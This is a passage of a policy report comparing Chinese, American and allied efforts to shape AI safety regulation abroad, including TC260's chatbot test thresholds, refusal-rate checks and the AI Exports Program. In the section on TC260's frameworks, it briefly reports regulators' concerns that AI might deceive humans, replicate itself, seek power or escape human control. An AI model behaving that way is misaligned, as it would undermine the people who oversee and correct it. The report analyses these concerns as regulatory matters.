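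Other programmes have a similar emphasis. Nanjing University of Information Science & Technology's *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Industry Applications for Belt and Road Countries* is the prospectus for a 14-day course with 25 places, commissioned by the Commerce Ministry. (The date is October 2024 in the header but October 2023 in the text.) Of the nine lecture topics, six are applications, including weather forecasting, marine science and the metaverse, and the others are an introduction to AI, Chinese culture and China's record on poverty. None is about safety or regulation. In the Academy for International Business Officials' *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Its Business Application for Belt and Road*, another Commerce Ministry course, from November 2023, AI governance is one item in a long list that begins with China's national conditions. Both documents were written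 before the courses took place, so the lecturers may have covered topics that are not listed.

Some courses focus on governance. In June 2025 the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization, ran one with the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators. China Daily (2025) reports that participants discussed data security and how to balance innovation with regulation. The World Internet Conference (2026) later advertised a course in Hong Kong on AI and cybersecurity, which drew applications from countries including Cambodia, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Oman. The Hangzhou study tour's agenda also included regulatory frameworks.

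These are the courses most likely to affect a country's rules, but some of their material comes from outside China. The GSMA has its own training programme for regulators, and the concept note for the Hangzhou tour cites a UN survey and OECD data alongside China's experience. If a participant later drafted an AI guideline at home, it would be hard to tell which of these sources the ideas came from.

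### What earlier training taught

Yau's study is the most detailed account of what Chinese training covers. Yau obtained 1,691 Commerce Ministry files describing 795 programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had moved teaching online. The files are planning documents that give each programme's aims, invited countries, instructors and content outline. Yau told RFE/RL that they make the case "in China's own words".

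Yau sorted the programmes into six groups. About 25% were "clearly authoritarian", meaning they explicitly taught practices such as state control of the media or the population. Another 10% were "potentially authoritarian", for instance because they taught technologies that a government could use for surveillance. Programmes on infrastructure and natural resources made up 22%. Another 7% might give China access to a country's security systems or help its information operations. The other 35% or so covered subjects like soybeans and pest control.

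The technical courses also included politics. In a seminar on port management for Central and Eastern European countries, at least two or three of the fifteen topics were about China's reforms, poverty reduction or handling of COVID-19. Yau concludes that China uses even these courses to credit its economic success to its political system. The AI courses fit this pattern. Two of the nine topics in Nanjing were unrelated to AI, and one of the speakers in April 2026 came from Fudan University's School of Marxism.

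Yau devised the categories, though, and another researcher might define "authoritarian" differently. Yau had outlines and instructors' names but no lecture texts, and inferred part of the message from one instructor's other writing. A lecture on poverty reduction may persuade an official that China is well run, but it won't help that official write rules on which AI systems need a licence.

Yau also found that most programmes required participants to submit a report beforehand on developments in their country, its partnerships with other governments and possible projects with China. Chinese embassies chose whom to invite. If the AI courses work in the same way, Chinese ministries will know which countries are drafting AI rules, who is helping them and which officials would welcome contact from China.

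### Whether the training changes rules

Yau did not try to measure the training's effects and explicitly left that to later research with local experts. The claim that training transfers a governance model is true only if an official learns about a Chinese rule on the course and then works on a draft in their own country, and the draft contains something recognizably Chinese that the drafters did not get from elsewhere. Neither Yau nor Basu, who wrote two years later, names an official or ministry for whom all of this happened.

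Yau writes that some countries have adopted parts of China's top-down internet regulation, and cites press reports on Thailand and on Vietnam's cybersecurity law. Vietnam's ruling party was among the first to which the Chinese Communist Party offered training in governance. But Yau does not connect the law to any course, and a one-party state has its own reasons to want to control the internet. Basu thinks domestic politics explains most of the worldwide spread of online content controls. Democracies such as India and Indonesia have also blocked content or shut down the internet, and Basu does not think they were simply copying China.

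Participants talk about gaining skills and contacts. Ahmed Saleh, who directs innovation and international digital affairs at Egypt's foreign ministry, came to the October 2025 workshop hoping to strengthen cooperation on AI between Egypt and China. Dmitry Barovik, a mathematician from Belarus, expected to gain knowledge and "a lot of friends for cooperation". Both were speaking to a Chinese government outlet, which had no reason to print complaints but would presumably have printed praise for Chinese AI regulation. Instead, the two men were impressed by China's technology, and Saleh also by how quickly China had organised three workshops. After the April 2026 course, some participants told the organisers they wanted joint research and help with developing talent.

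On this evidence, the courses are more likely to influence what a country buys than how it regulates. An official who has spent two weeks with Chinese suppliers will know their products and whom to ask about them. The official could also influence a rule later by asking a former lecturer for an example to follow. Yau advises governments to debrief everyone who returns from a Chinese course, which would help show how often this happens. A ministry could then compare its debriefing records with the list of people who drafted its AI rules.

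## The technical standards of China's committee TC260

Documents from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) explain what China's AI safety rules require in practice. The committee belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but its AI work is guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of AI and the internet. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as an organization under the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed into new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and that it maintains its influence through TC260's yearly documents.

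Companies that have to follow the standards help write them. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard on the security of generative AI, lists 41 drafting organizations, all Chinese. They include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The word *anquan* in the standard's Chinese title means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why the same document covers hacking, biased answers and political speech.

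### How the standards bind companies in China

A commercial seller's listing, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes the 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as "recommended", so it is formally voluntary. TC260 also publishes practice guidelines and technical documents, which aren't national standards.

TC260's standards get their legal force from the CAC's filing system. In July 2023 the CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* explains that developers of large models have to file with the authorities before offering their products. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, told companies how to test a service before filing and to submit the results. A company could run the test itself or hire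 an assessor. It could use measures other than those in the document if it explained them and proved that they were equally safe. This resembles the European presumption of conformity.

GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It also supports filing, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both texts, doubts that China can enforce the stricter provisions while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

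### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader, is not binding and contains no test. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its own framework into standards and regulations much faster. TC260 has published a new edition every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 13 risks inherent in the technology, such as poisoned training data, and 13 that arise from its use, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It does not rank them. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which sets separate duties for each of its four risk levels.

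Framework 2.0 added a third category, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. These include lost jobs, demand for electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also introduced five risk grades, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the grade:

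- the application scenario, meaning what the system is for
- its level of intelligence
- the scale on which people use it

A model that answers questions about bus times in one town would presumably get a low grade. If the transport ministry connected the same model to railway signals across the country, the scenario and scale would change, but the level of intelligence would not. The grade should rise, but SESEC's summary gives no formula for how much. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a separate standard on grading. A foreign ministry that adopted the five grades in 2025 would have had to decide for itself which grade each system belonged in.

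| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems, without levels | Five grades, three factors | An appendix of grading principles |
| Loss of control | Last of the 26 risks | A governance principle, with an appendix on trustworthy AI | Keeps the principle and the appendix |
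| Guidelines arranged by | Who is responsible: developers, providers, users | Stage in the system's life | Stage in the system's life |

**Open-source misuse.** In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 warned that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products that companies build on it. Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. In it, TC260 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" of their own. The only remedy it proposed was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from open-source and foundation models, which does little about criminals who retrain a model on purpose. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy "unsatisfying". It also gives an adopting country little help in deciding which open-weight models to allow in a hospital or a ministry.

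**Loss of control.** In 2024 TC260 wrote that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans, but put this risk last on its list. A year later it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a passage that does not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence. The remedies are human control at critical stages, with people making the final decision, and "circuit breakers" or "one-click control" for extreme situations. Only whoever runs the system can use these measures, so a developer cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

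Framework 2.0 explains the weapons risk better than version 1.0 did. Training data may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a model that can also search outside documents may help a terrorist find the rest. One countermeasure, keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

TC260 released the third edition of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) newly emphasizes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its appendix on managing their risks takes up 14 pages in English, compared with four for the grading principles. China Daily also mentioned agents in its headline, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework's preface raises the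 possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

The yearly revision makes the framework hard to cite abroad. A national guideline that names Framework 2.0 already refers to an old edition. If it cited "the latest edition" instead, TC260 could change that country's guidance every September.

### The test for generative AI

GB/T 45654-2025 is much easier to turn into a rule because it has numbers. It lists 31 content risks in five groups: "socialist core values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), the rights of other people (seven), and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information (two). The tester checks samples of the training data and the model's answers against this list.

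| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a source of training data | If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| People check training data | At least 4,000 items, 96% acceptable | At least 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video), 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | At least 10% of all data, 98% acceptable | At least 10% for each type, 98% acceptable |
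| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries | Same |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000, covering every language and type of output |
| People check answers | At least 1,000 questions, 90% acceptable | Same |
| Software checks answers | At least 1,000 questions by keyword and 1,000 by classifier, 90% acceptable each time | At least 1,000 questions by keyword, classifier or similar means, 90% acceptable |
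| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300, at most 5% refused | Same |

A classifier is a model trained to sort content into categories. The must-answer questions prevent a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The 2025 text barely changed the numbers in the 2024 text, but it changed their status. The 2024 text required the pass rates and only recommended the bank sizes. The 2025 text puts the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers in the main body, and puts the refusal rates, the bank sizes and the checks on training data in an appendix marked "for reference". A country could therefore cite the standard and still let its regulator choose a different refusal test.

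TC260 also narrowed the range of dangers the document covers. In the 2024 text, it told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, replicate or modify itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits that passage, and its list of 31 risks doesn't mention these dangers. The standard now requires regular checks for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker control a model. But its test is of content, so a country that adopts it will need another source for tests of dangerous capabilities.

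### Testing an imported chatbot

Suppose a communications regulator in an importing country wants to test a Chinese chatbot that produces only text, in English and Swahili. The regulator uses the 2025 method and rewrites the questions for its own country.

1. It writes at least 2,000 test questions. The standard sets a minimum of 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14, or 850 + 280 = 1,130. The regulator can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse and 500 that it must answer.
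2. It draws 1,000 of the test questions at random, and staff read the answers. They find 84 that contain a listed risk, so 916 out of 1,000, or 91.6%, are acceptable. The chatbot passes this check.
3. It draws another 1,000 and checks the answers with software, which flags 107. That leaves 89.3%, just under the 90% limit, and the chatbot fails.
4. It draws 300 must-refuse questions. The chatbot needs to refuse at least 285 and refuses 288, or 96%, which is a pass.
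5. It draws 300 must-answer questions. The chatbot may refuse at most 15 and refuses 12, or 4%, another pass.

The chatbot fails overall because the standard requires it to achieve every expected result, so the regulator can't average the results of the human and software checks. The regulator's staff should read the 107 flagged answers, since a keyword filter can easily flag a harmless answer, such as one about the history of terrorism. The developer could then retrain the model and try again.

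Checking the training data is harder because an importing government will seldom have access to it. The government would have to get the developer's cooperation, rely on records from China or skip this check. People must review 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at most 160 may be unacceptable. If the developer trained the model on 50 million documents, software would also have to check 5 million of them and could flag no more than 100,000.

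Testing the answers takes little work by comparison. At two minutes an answer, one person could read the 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. Writing good questions would take longer, particularly in Swahili, and under the standard providers should update the question banks every month. The banks must cover each language the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions per language.

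Small samples also make close results unreliable. A chatbot that would refuse only 94% of all the questions it should refuse has a better than one-in-four chance of refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. A developer that can keep retaking the test will probably pass before long without improving the model.

More seriously, the 90% pass rate treats all 31 risks alike. For some risks, such as endangering someone's physical or mental health, the standard requires only 20 of the 2,000 questions, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all ten and lose only one percentage point. The regulator could fix this by setting a separate pass rate for each risk. It should probably also require a minimum number of jailbreak attempts, since the standard sets none.

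### What the regulator has to rewrite

| Part of the test | Use in another country |
|---|---|
| Sample sizes and pass rates | Transfer unchanged |
| Discrimination (9 risks) | Transfers almost unchanged, with questions about local groups |
| Commercial violations (5) and other people's rights (7) | The headings transfer, but local law decides what counts as defamation or infringement |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services (2) | Transfers, though "mainstream perception" is a doubtful measure of accuracy |
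| "Socialist core values" (8) | Needs rewriting, though terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence have counterparts elsewhere |
| Must-answer questions | Replace nine subjects about China; keep gender, age, occupation and health |
| Keyword library | Needs a new list in every local language |

The "socialist core values" group includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity. Few democracies could test for harm to the national image without restricting ordinary criticism of the government. The group also covers any other content prohibited by law, and a foreign regulator could keep that item and apply it to content banned by its own country's criminal code.

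The must-answer questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot may refuse only 5% of these questions, and its answers elsewhere in the test must not harm the national image. Together, the two requirements favor models that readily discuss Chinese politics in terms the state accepts. A Kenyan regulator could use the must-answer format for the harmless purpose of checking whether an imported chatbot will discuss Kenyan elections. An authoritarian government could just as easily adapt the test to favor chatbots that discuss its own politics in terms it accepts.

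This would complicate the mutual recognition of safety assessments that China's Action Plan suggests. At least 400 of the 2,000 test questions must come from the "socialist core values" group, and a developer may include more. A foreign regulator couldn't tell from a Chinese certificate with a score of 93% how the model did on the questions that matter elsewhere. The regulator would need the results for each risk, and preferably the model's answers.

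### Labels and newer standards

Content labelling moved quickly from draft to working rule. TC260 had a practice guideline on labelling the output of generative AI in 2023, and SESEC listed a labelling standard among four open for public comment in 2024. By October 2025, China had finalized labelling standards and put them into effect, according to Sheehan and Singer. GB/T 45654-2025 requires images and videos to carry labels that meet the national rules.

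Version 1.0 of the framework gives two reasons for labels. Without them, people may not know they are dealing with AI or where content came from. TC260 was also worried about realistic fakes that get past face and voice recognition, but fraudsters can leave labels off. Framework 2.0 therefore adds detection tools for settings such as court evidence and government information. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers China's approach to labelling to be in line with American and European practice. If so, a labelling rule in another country is poor evidence of Chinese influence.

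TC260's newer documents deal with narrower subjects. In September 2025 it issued practice guidelines on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. From 29 July to 12 August 2026 it consulted on guidelines for browsers with built-in AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice*. The industry ministry has a separate programme. In March 2026 it sought comments on 121 planned industry standards, including one on the secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. This consultation appears among the related headlines in 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). A small foreign regulator that wants to follow China's AI standards therefore has to watch several series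 of documents from more than one body.

### How the standards reach other countries

Language is the most obvious barrier, and TC260 has removed it only for the framework, which has an official English translation of every edition. To read GB/T 45654-2025, China's chatbot test, in English, foreign officials can buy a translation from a commercial seller or use a free one from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's translation is dated May 2026, 13 months after China issued the standard.

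Experts disagree about whether TC260 wrote the framework for foreigners. SESEC called version 1.0 a "neutral and highly adaptable tool" that was well suited to adoption abroad. But the text lists threats to "ideological security" among the risks and accuses "certain countries" of using export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain. Other governments may not want either in their own guidance. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, noting that China released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the UN General Assembly a week later. In their view, it shows other countries a Chinese approach but was not written to prepare for any particular international agreement. The framework has led to domestic standards, which supports this, but other countries could still find it useful.

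TC260's methods could also spread through the ITU or through ISO/IEC, where Singapore has proposed a testing standard. China would almost certainly have to remove the "socialist core values" from a proposal to win over other national members, though the sample sizes and refusal rates might remain. A country that adopted the resulting standard would cite an ISO number, and only the drafting records would show its Chinese origin. A bilateral agreement on standards, such as one to accept each other's test reports, would be easier to trace.

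Products can also carry the standards abroad. The 90% pass rate in GB/T 45654-2025 applies to "model-generated content", the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer can't meet it with a keyword filter alone, so it has to train acceptable behaviour into the model. The model keeps that behaviour when the developer exports it or releases the weights, even without the filters used on the developer's Chinese website. But the developer might release a different version abroad, and a user with the weights can retrain them.

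The 2024 text applied to services for the public "within the People's Republic of China", while the 2025 definition refers only to services for "the public". This change gives the standard no force abroad, but it makes the text slightly easier for drafters in other countries to adapt.

SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer name no foreign law or guideline that cites a TC260 document. This is weak evidence that none exists, because all three wrote soon after a framework came out, before other governments had much time to use it. Even without a citation, borrowing from the chatbot test would be easier to detect than borrowing from the framework. If a foreign testing manual required 96% of a human-checked sample of training data to be acceptable, and 98% of a software-checked sample, its drafters had very probably read TC260's numbers.

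## The American AI Exports Program and US standards work

The main American offer to importing countries is a "full-stack" package of computing hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. US officials promote these packages to foreign governments and companies under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, one purpose of the order is to get American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide along with the technology.

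At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said he wanted American technology to work with other countries' own technologies, data and languages, "rather than imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. But in April William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said the programme would help to build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to a press release by the International Trade Administration, the department's export promotion agency.

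The two men may not disagree. The administration dislikes rules from international bodies. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told the summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". That objection does not extend to American standards that come with a purchase, because the buyer has chosen them, at least formally. The United States also signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and the rest of the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and that the United States had not signed the Paris summit's statement a year earlier.

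Kratsios did recommend regulating AI by updating existing rules, sector by sector and use by use, which he said "best allows adoption". A health regulator would then cover diagnostic software and a central bank would cover automated lending, without a general AI law like Europe's. The influence of this advice would be very hard to detect, because a government that followed it would look much like one that had not yet written an AI law.

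### Finance and national champions

In New Delhi, Kratsios announced a World Bank fund, a scheme to include foreign companies, a volunteer corps and a project on standards for AI agents.

The US Treasury is launching the fund to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. The barriers Kratsios described were the costs of data centres, semiconductors and power, though a regulator's lack of a testing laboratory could well count as one too. Neither the White House nor MeriTalk gives the size of the fund. Other new American finance is more clearly for purchases. The law firm Pillsbury describes the Export-Import Bank's ExportAI initiative, launched on 21 May 2026, as financing support for exports that Commerce has selected. The State Department announced $200 million for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific.

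Under the National Champions Initiative, Commerce includes a partner country's leading AI companies in packages for that country. Normally, Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company behind a package's model. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) relaxes this rule in exceptional cases, letting a foreign company supply the models, or the largest share of the hardware, in its home market. This might help the country's regulator, because the developer would have local staff and answer to local courts. It might also make strict rules harder to pass, since the national champion could be the first company to fail a new safety test.

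### One package from selection to use

Companies submitted 78 applications between April and the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The agency had planned to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, which suggested decisions by about September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 lead companies on the list.

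By then Commerce was writing "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". The International Trade Administration now calls the American AI Exports Program the "American SI Exports Program" and Trump's AI Action Plan the "SI Action Plan".

One of the 33 packages comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes AI agents that use Salesforce's own xGen models or other companies' models, with data management tools from the software firm Informatica, all running on Salesforce's cloud. A labour ministry could buy this package to handle unemployment claims, using the agents to read each claim, ask for missing documents and update the ministry's records. The country's AI regulator would want to know how often the agents reject valid claims and how easily claimants can trick them into approving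 false ones.

Salesforce's real package has passed the first two steps below. The later ones apply the programme's published terms to the imaginary ministry.

| Step | What happens | What the buyer's regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Salesforce describes its security measures to Commerce and names the standards they meet | Nothing, unless Salesforce shares the description |
| Selection | Commerce adds the package to its "menu" | A public listing, but no test or training |
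| Promotion | US commercial diplomats present the package to the ministry | Nothing, unless the ministry brings the regulator into the talks |
| Export review and finance | US agencies may give licence applications priority and refer the deal to lenders | Nothing, as American officials review the export for American purposes |
| Contract | The ministry and the consortium agree terms | A standard or a test, if the ministry asks for one |
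| Installation | The consortium sets up the system, perhaps with a local partner and American volunteers | Possibly training, though mainly for the ministry's own staff |
| Use | The agents handle claims | Logs and incident reports, if the contract or local law requires them |

Commerce judges packages on compliance with the programme's rules, American policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. Its criteria don't include accuracy, bias or dangerous capabilities, but a buyer could easily mistake selection for a safety check, particularly as Commerce calls the packages on its menu "vetted". For cybersecurity, Commerce looks for results in line with American standards, and it names NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Special Publication 800-53B, a set of baseline controls for information systems. A package that met both would probably protect claimants' records from hackers but might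 still reject valid claims.

Commerce also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets", which partly supports Kratsios's assurance. A country with its own security framework can reasonably ask sellers to meet it. Where there is none, sellers will presumably use NIST's, so American standards are most likely to become the default in countries with the fewest standards of their own.

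The ministry has the most influence over the contract. If it writes the Cybersecurity Framework into the terms, that American standard becomes binding for the system. Without such a clause, the purchase is not evidence that the country has adopted an American safety rule.

The Department of Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for a second type of application, from "on-demand" groups of companies formed around a particular deal. It requires these groups to supply only the layers that the deal needs. A ministry that already has cloud services could buy just the agents, which should be cheaper. But the new supplier would be responsible for only part of the system, and the ministry would have to check that the parts are secure together.

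### The Tech Prosperity Corps

The volunteers in the installation step would come from a new branch of the Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad. MeriTalk reported plans for up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. China's leader promised the same number of training places over the same period, but a volunteer provides far more help than a place on a two-week course. A posting lasts 12 to 27 months, including three months of training, according to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps*. A country can get volunteers only if it buys AI through the exports programme, requests them and already hosts the Peace Corps.

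Most of the tasks suggested for volunteers involve getting people to use AI products, such as helping teachers plan lessons with AI or training farmers to use a crop-monitoring app. One is closer to rule-making, because after a country buys an AI system for health care, volunteers would help a hospital fit it into its routines and "develop appropriate data and privacy protocols". Such a protocol could set who may read the transcripts of patients' visits, which would be a small safety rule that other hospitals could copy.

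The volunteers are unlikely to help a regulator test a model. They can work in national government agencies, but the examples are all in health, education and agriculture. Applicants can qualify with an associate's or bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, which need not be computer science. Their mentors come from partner companies, which may include the supplier of the product. Volunteers may also advise on where buying AI would do the most good, so a ministry that wants an independent opinion should ask somebody else as well.

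The corps had probably posted no volunteers by early December 2026. The Peace Corps hoped to start service as early as autumn 2026, after the first sales through the programme, and it named no host country. Commerce selected the first packages in mid-November, so governments had hardly any time to buy one, request volunteers and receive them. Volunteers train for three months, so they probably won't start work before spring 2027.

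### CAISI and standards for AI agents

A foreign regulator that wants a test or a standard would do better to start with CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publishes its guidance for free, so a regulator can use it whether or not its country buys American AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after the British AI summit of 2023. Under Biden, its main work with other governments was founding the allied network, to which it still belongs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a new mandate. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrates on risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. Lutnick's mandate includes representing American interests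 against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology.

CAISI is an awkward adviser to foreign regulators on how to test American models, because its job includes arguing against foreign rules that it considers too burdensome. Its technical advice may still be good, and the allied network's use of NIST AI 800-2 suggests that other governments can judge a testing method on its merits.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is the part of the New Delhi announcement most likely to produce something a regulator can cite. According to MeriTalk, CAISI and its partners will help industry write agent standards and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. They will also support open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents and other software communicate, and do research on agent security and identity.

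The labour ministry's records system has to check which agent is requesting a change and on whose authority, or a fraudster's agent could pose as the ministry's. An agreed standard for agent identity would let the regulator demand the same proof from every supplier, American or Chinese, instead of studying each product separately, which a small office can't do.

At its launch, the initiative was only a promise of research and guidelines. China's TC260 has since published its own guidance on the risks of agents, so importing countries may soon choose between Chinese and American guidance. CAISI's methods, like TC260's, could spread further through ISO or the IEC, but American industry would then lose some control over the drafting.

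### Leaving the capacity-building bodies

While preparing these initiatives, the administration gave up some older ones. At the start of 2026, the United States left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on cyber capacity building, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. Basu also points to cuts to the budget and staff of the State Department's cyber diplomacy offices. Civil society groups that the department had funded to counter China's diplomacy on norms and standards also lost capacity.

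Neither body specialised in AI safety, so the effect on AI regulators is indirect. It may still be considerable in small countries, where the same officials often handle AI, cybersecurity and data protection. A government must buy American products before it can request a volunteer from the newer Tech Prosperity Corps, which was not a condition of taking part in the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

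### Reliability as a foreign buyer sees it

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the government's new arrangements for advanced models as a licensing system in practice.

Nineteen days is a long time for a ministry abroad that has built a public service on one of those models, because people who have lost their jobs can't wait that long for somebody to read their claims. Choosing a package selected by Commerce would not have protected the ministry, since the International Trade Administration expressly declines to guarantee an export licence for a selected package. In the same week that Commerce named the 33 packages, it also issued new licence requirements for advanced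 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

So one department promotes the packages, controls their export and, through NIST, writes the standards. A buyer can't tell which of these jobs will take priority when they conflict.

Buyers can limit the risk by running an open-weight model on their own servers, where it keeps working after its developer withdraws it. Commerce allows such models in the packages, including foreign ones if an American company deploys and supports them and they don't come from a "country of concern" such as China. Salesforce's platform runs models from several companies, so the labour ministry might be able to switch. But it would have to test the replacement first, because a different model will make different mistakes with the same claims. A regulator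 could require every public service that depends on AI to name a second model and test both.

Chinese open-weight models do well by this measure. A buyer worried about jailbreaks might still prefer an American model that could become unavailable for three weeks over a Chinese model that is always available but easier to misuse.

### Whether buyers want rules as well

The administration argues that importing countries need technology first. Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI, and urged them to use it in health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services. He described sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology while keeping sensitive data at home and giving local companies time to develop their own technology. He advised against trying to build everything domestically. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies,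 a Brussels think tank, had similarly concluded in a joint report that complete self-sufficiency was out of reach for most countries.

Importing governments often talk as if they agree. Cambodia's prime minister, for example, asked for models and computing power at WAICO's launch. A government in a hurry may well prefer an offer without regulatory conditions to one that comes with a course on risk classification.

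But under "managed interdependence", the joint report's alternative to self-sufficiency, governments would, besides buying well, map what they depend on, use several suppliers, and write standards and procurement rules that let the parts work together. Officials would do most of this work, and the exports programme offers them little help with it. Even sovereignty in Kratsios's sense seems to require some ability to test models, since a ministry can keep its data in the country and still not know how the model behaves.

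Basu argues that the US AI Action Plan's diplomacy is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies, with no agenda of its own, and that the American retreat gives China an opening. The first claim is slightly too strong, because sector-by-sector regulation and the agent standards do form an agenda, though a thin one, and neither offers foreign regulators much help. The second claim depends on China being ready to fill the gap, and its courses for foreign officials have mostly covered industrial uses of AI. Drafters looking for a finished law to adapt are more likely to find one in the EU than in China.

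In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a different criticism. They want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might pursue such deals without the programme. Commerce does favour proposals for markets where American support could sway a buyer who is also considering a supplier from a country of concern. But applicants didn't need a named buyer, and Commerce set no limit on the number of packages.

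Companies have little reason of their own to train the buyer's regulator, so adding this training would partly address both criticisms. Commerce already lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" among the optional items in a proposal. In the next round, it could make them compulsory and require that some of the training go to the officials who will have to judge the system.

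## Joint testing by the British and allied AI institutes

Government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The same ten were members in July 2026. In their mission statement, they described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network mostly produces test methods, which officials need to judge imported AI systems.

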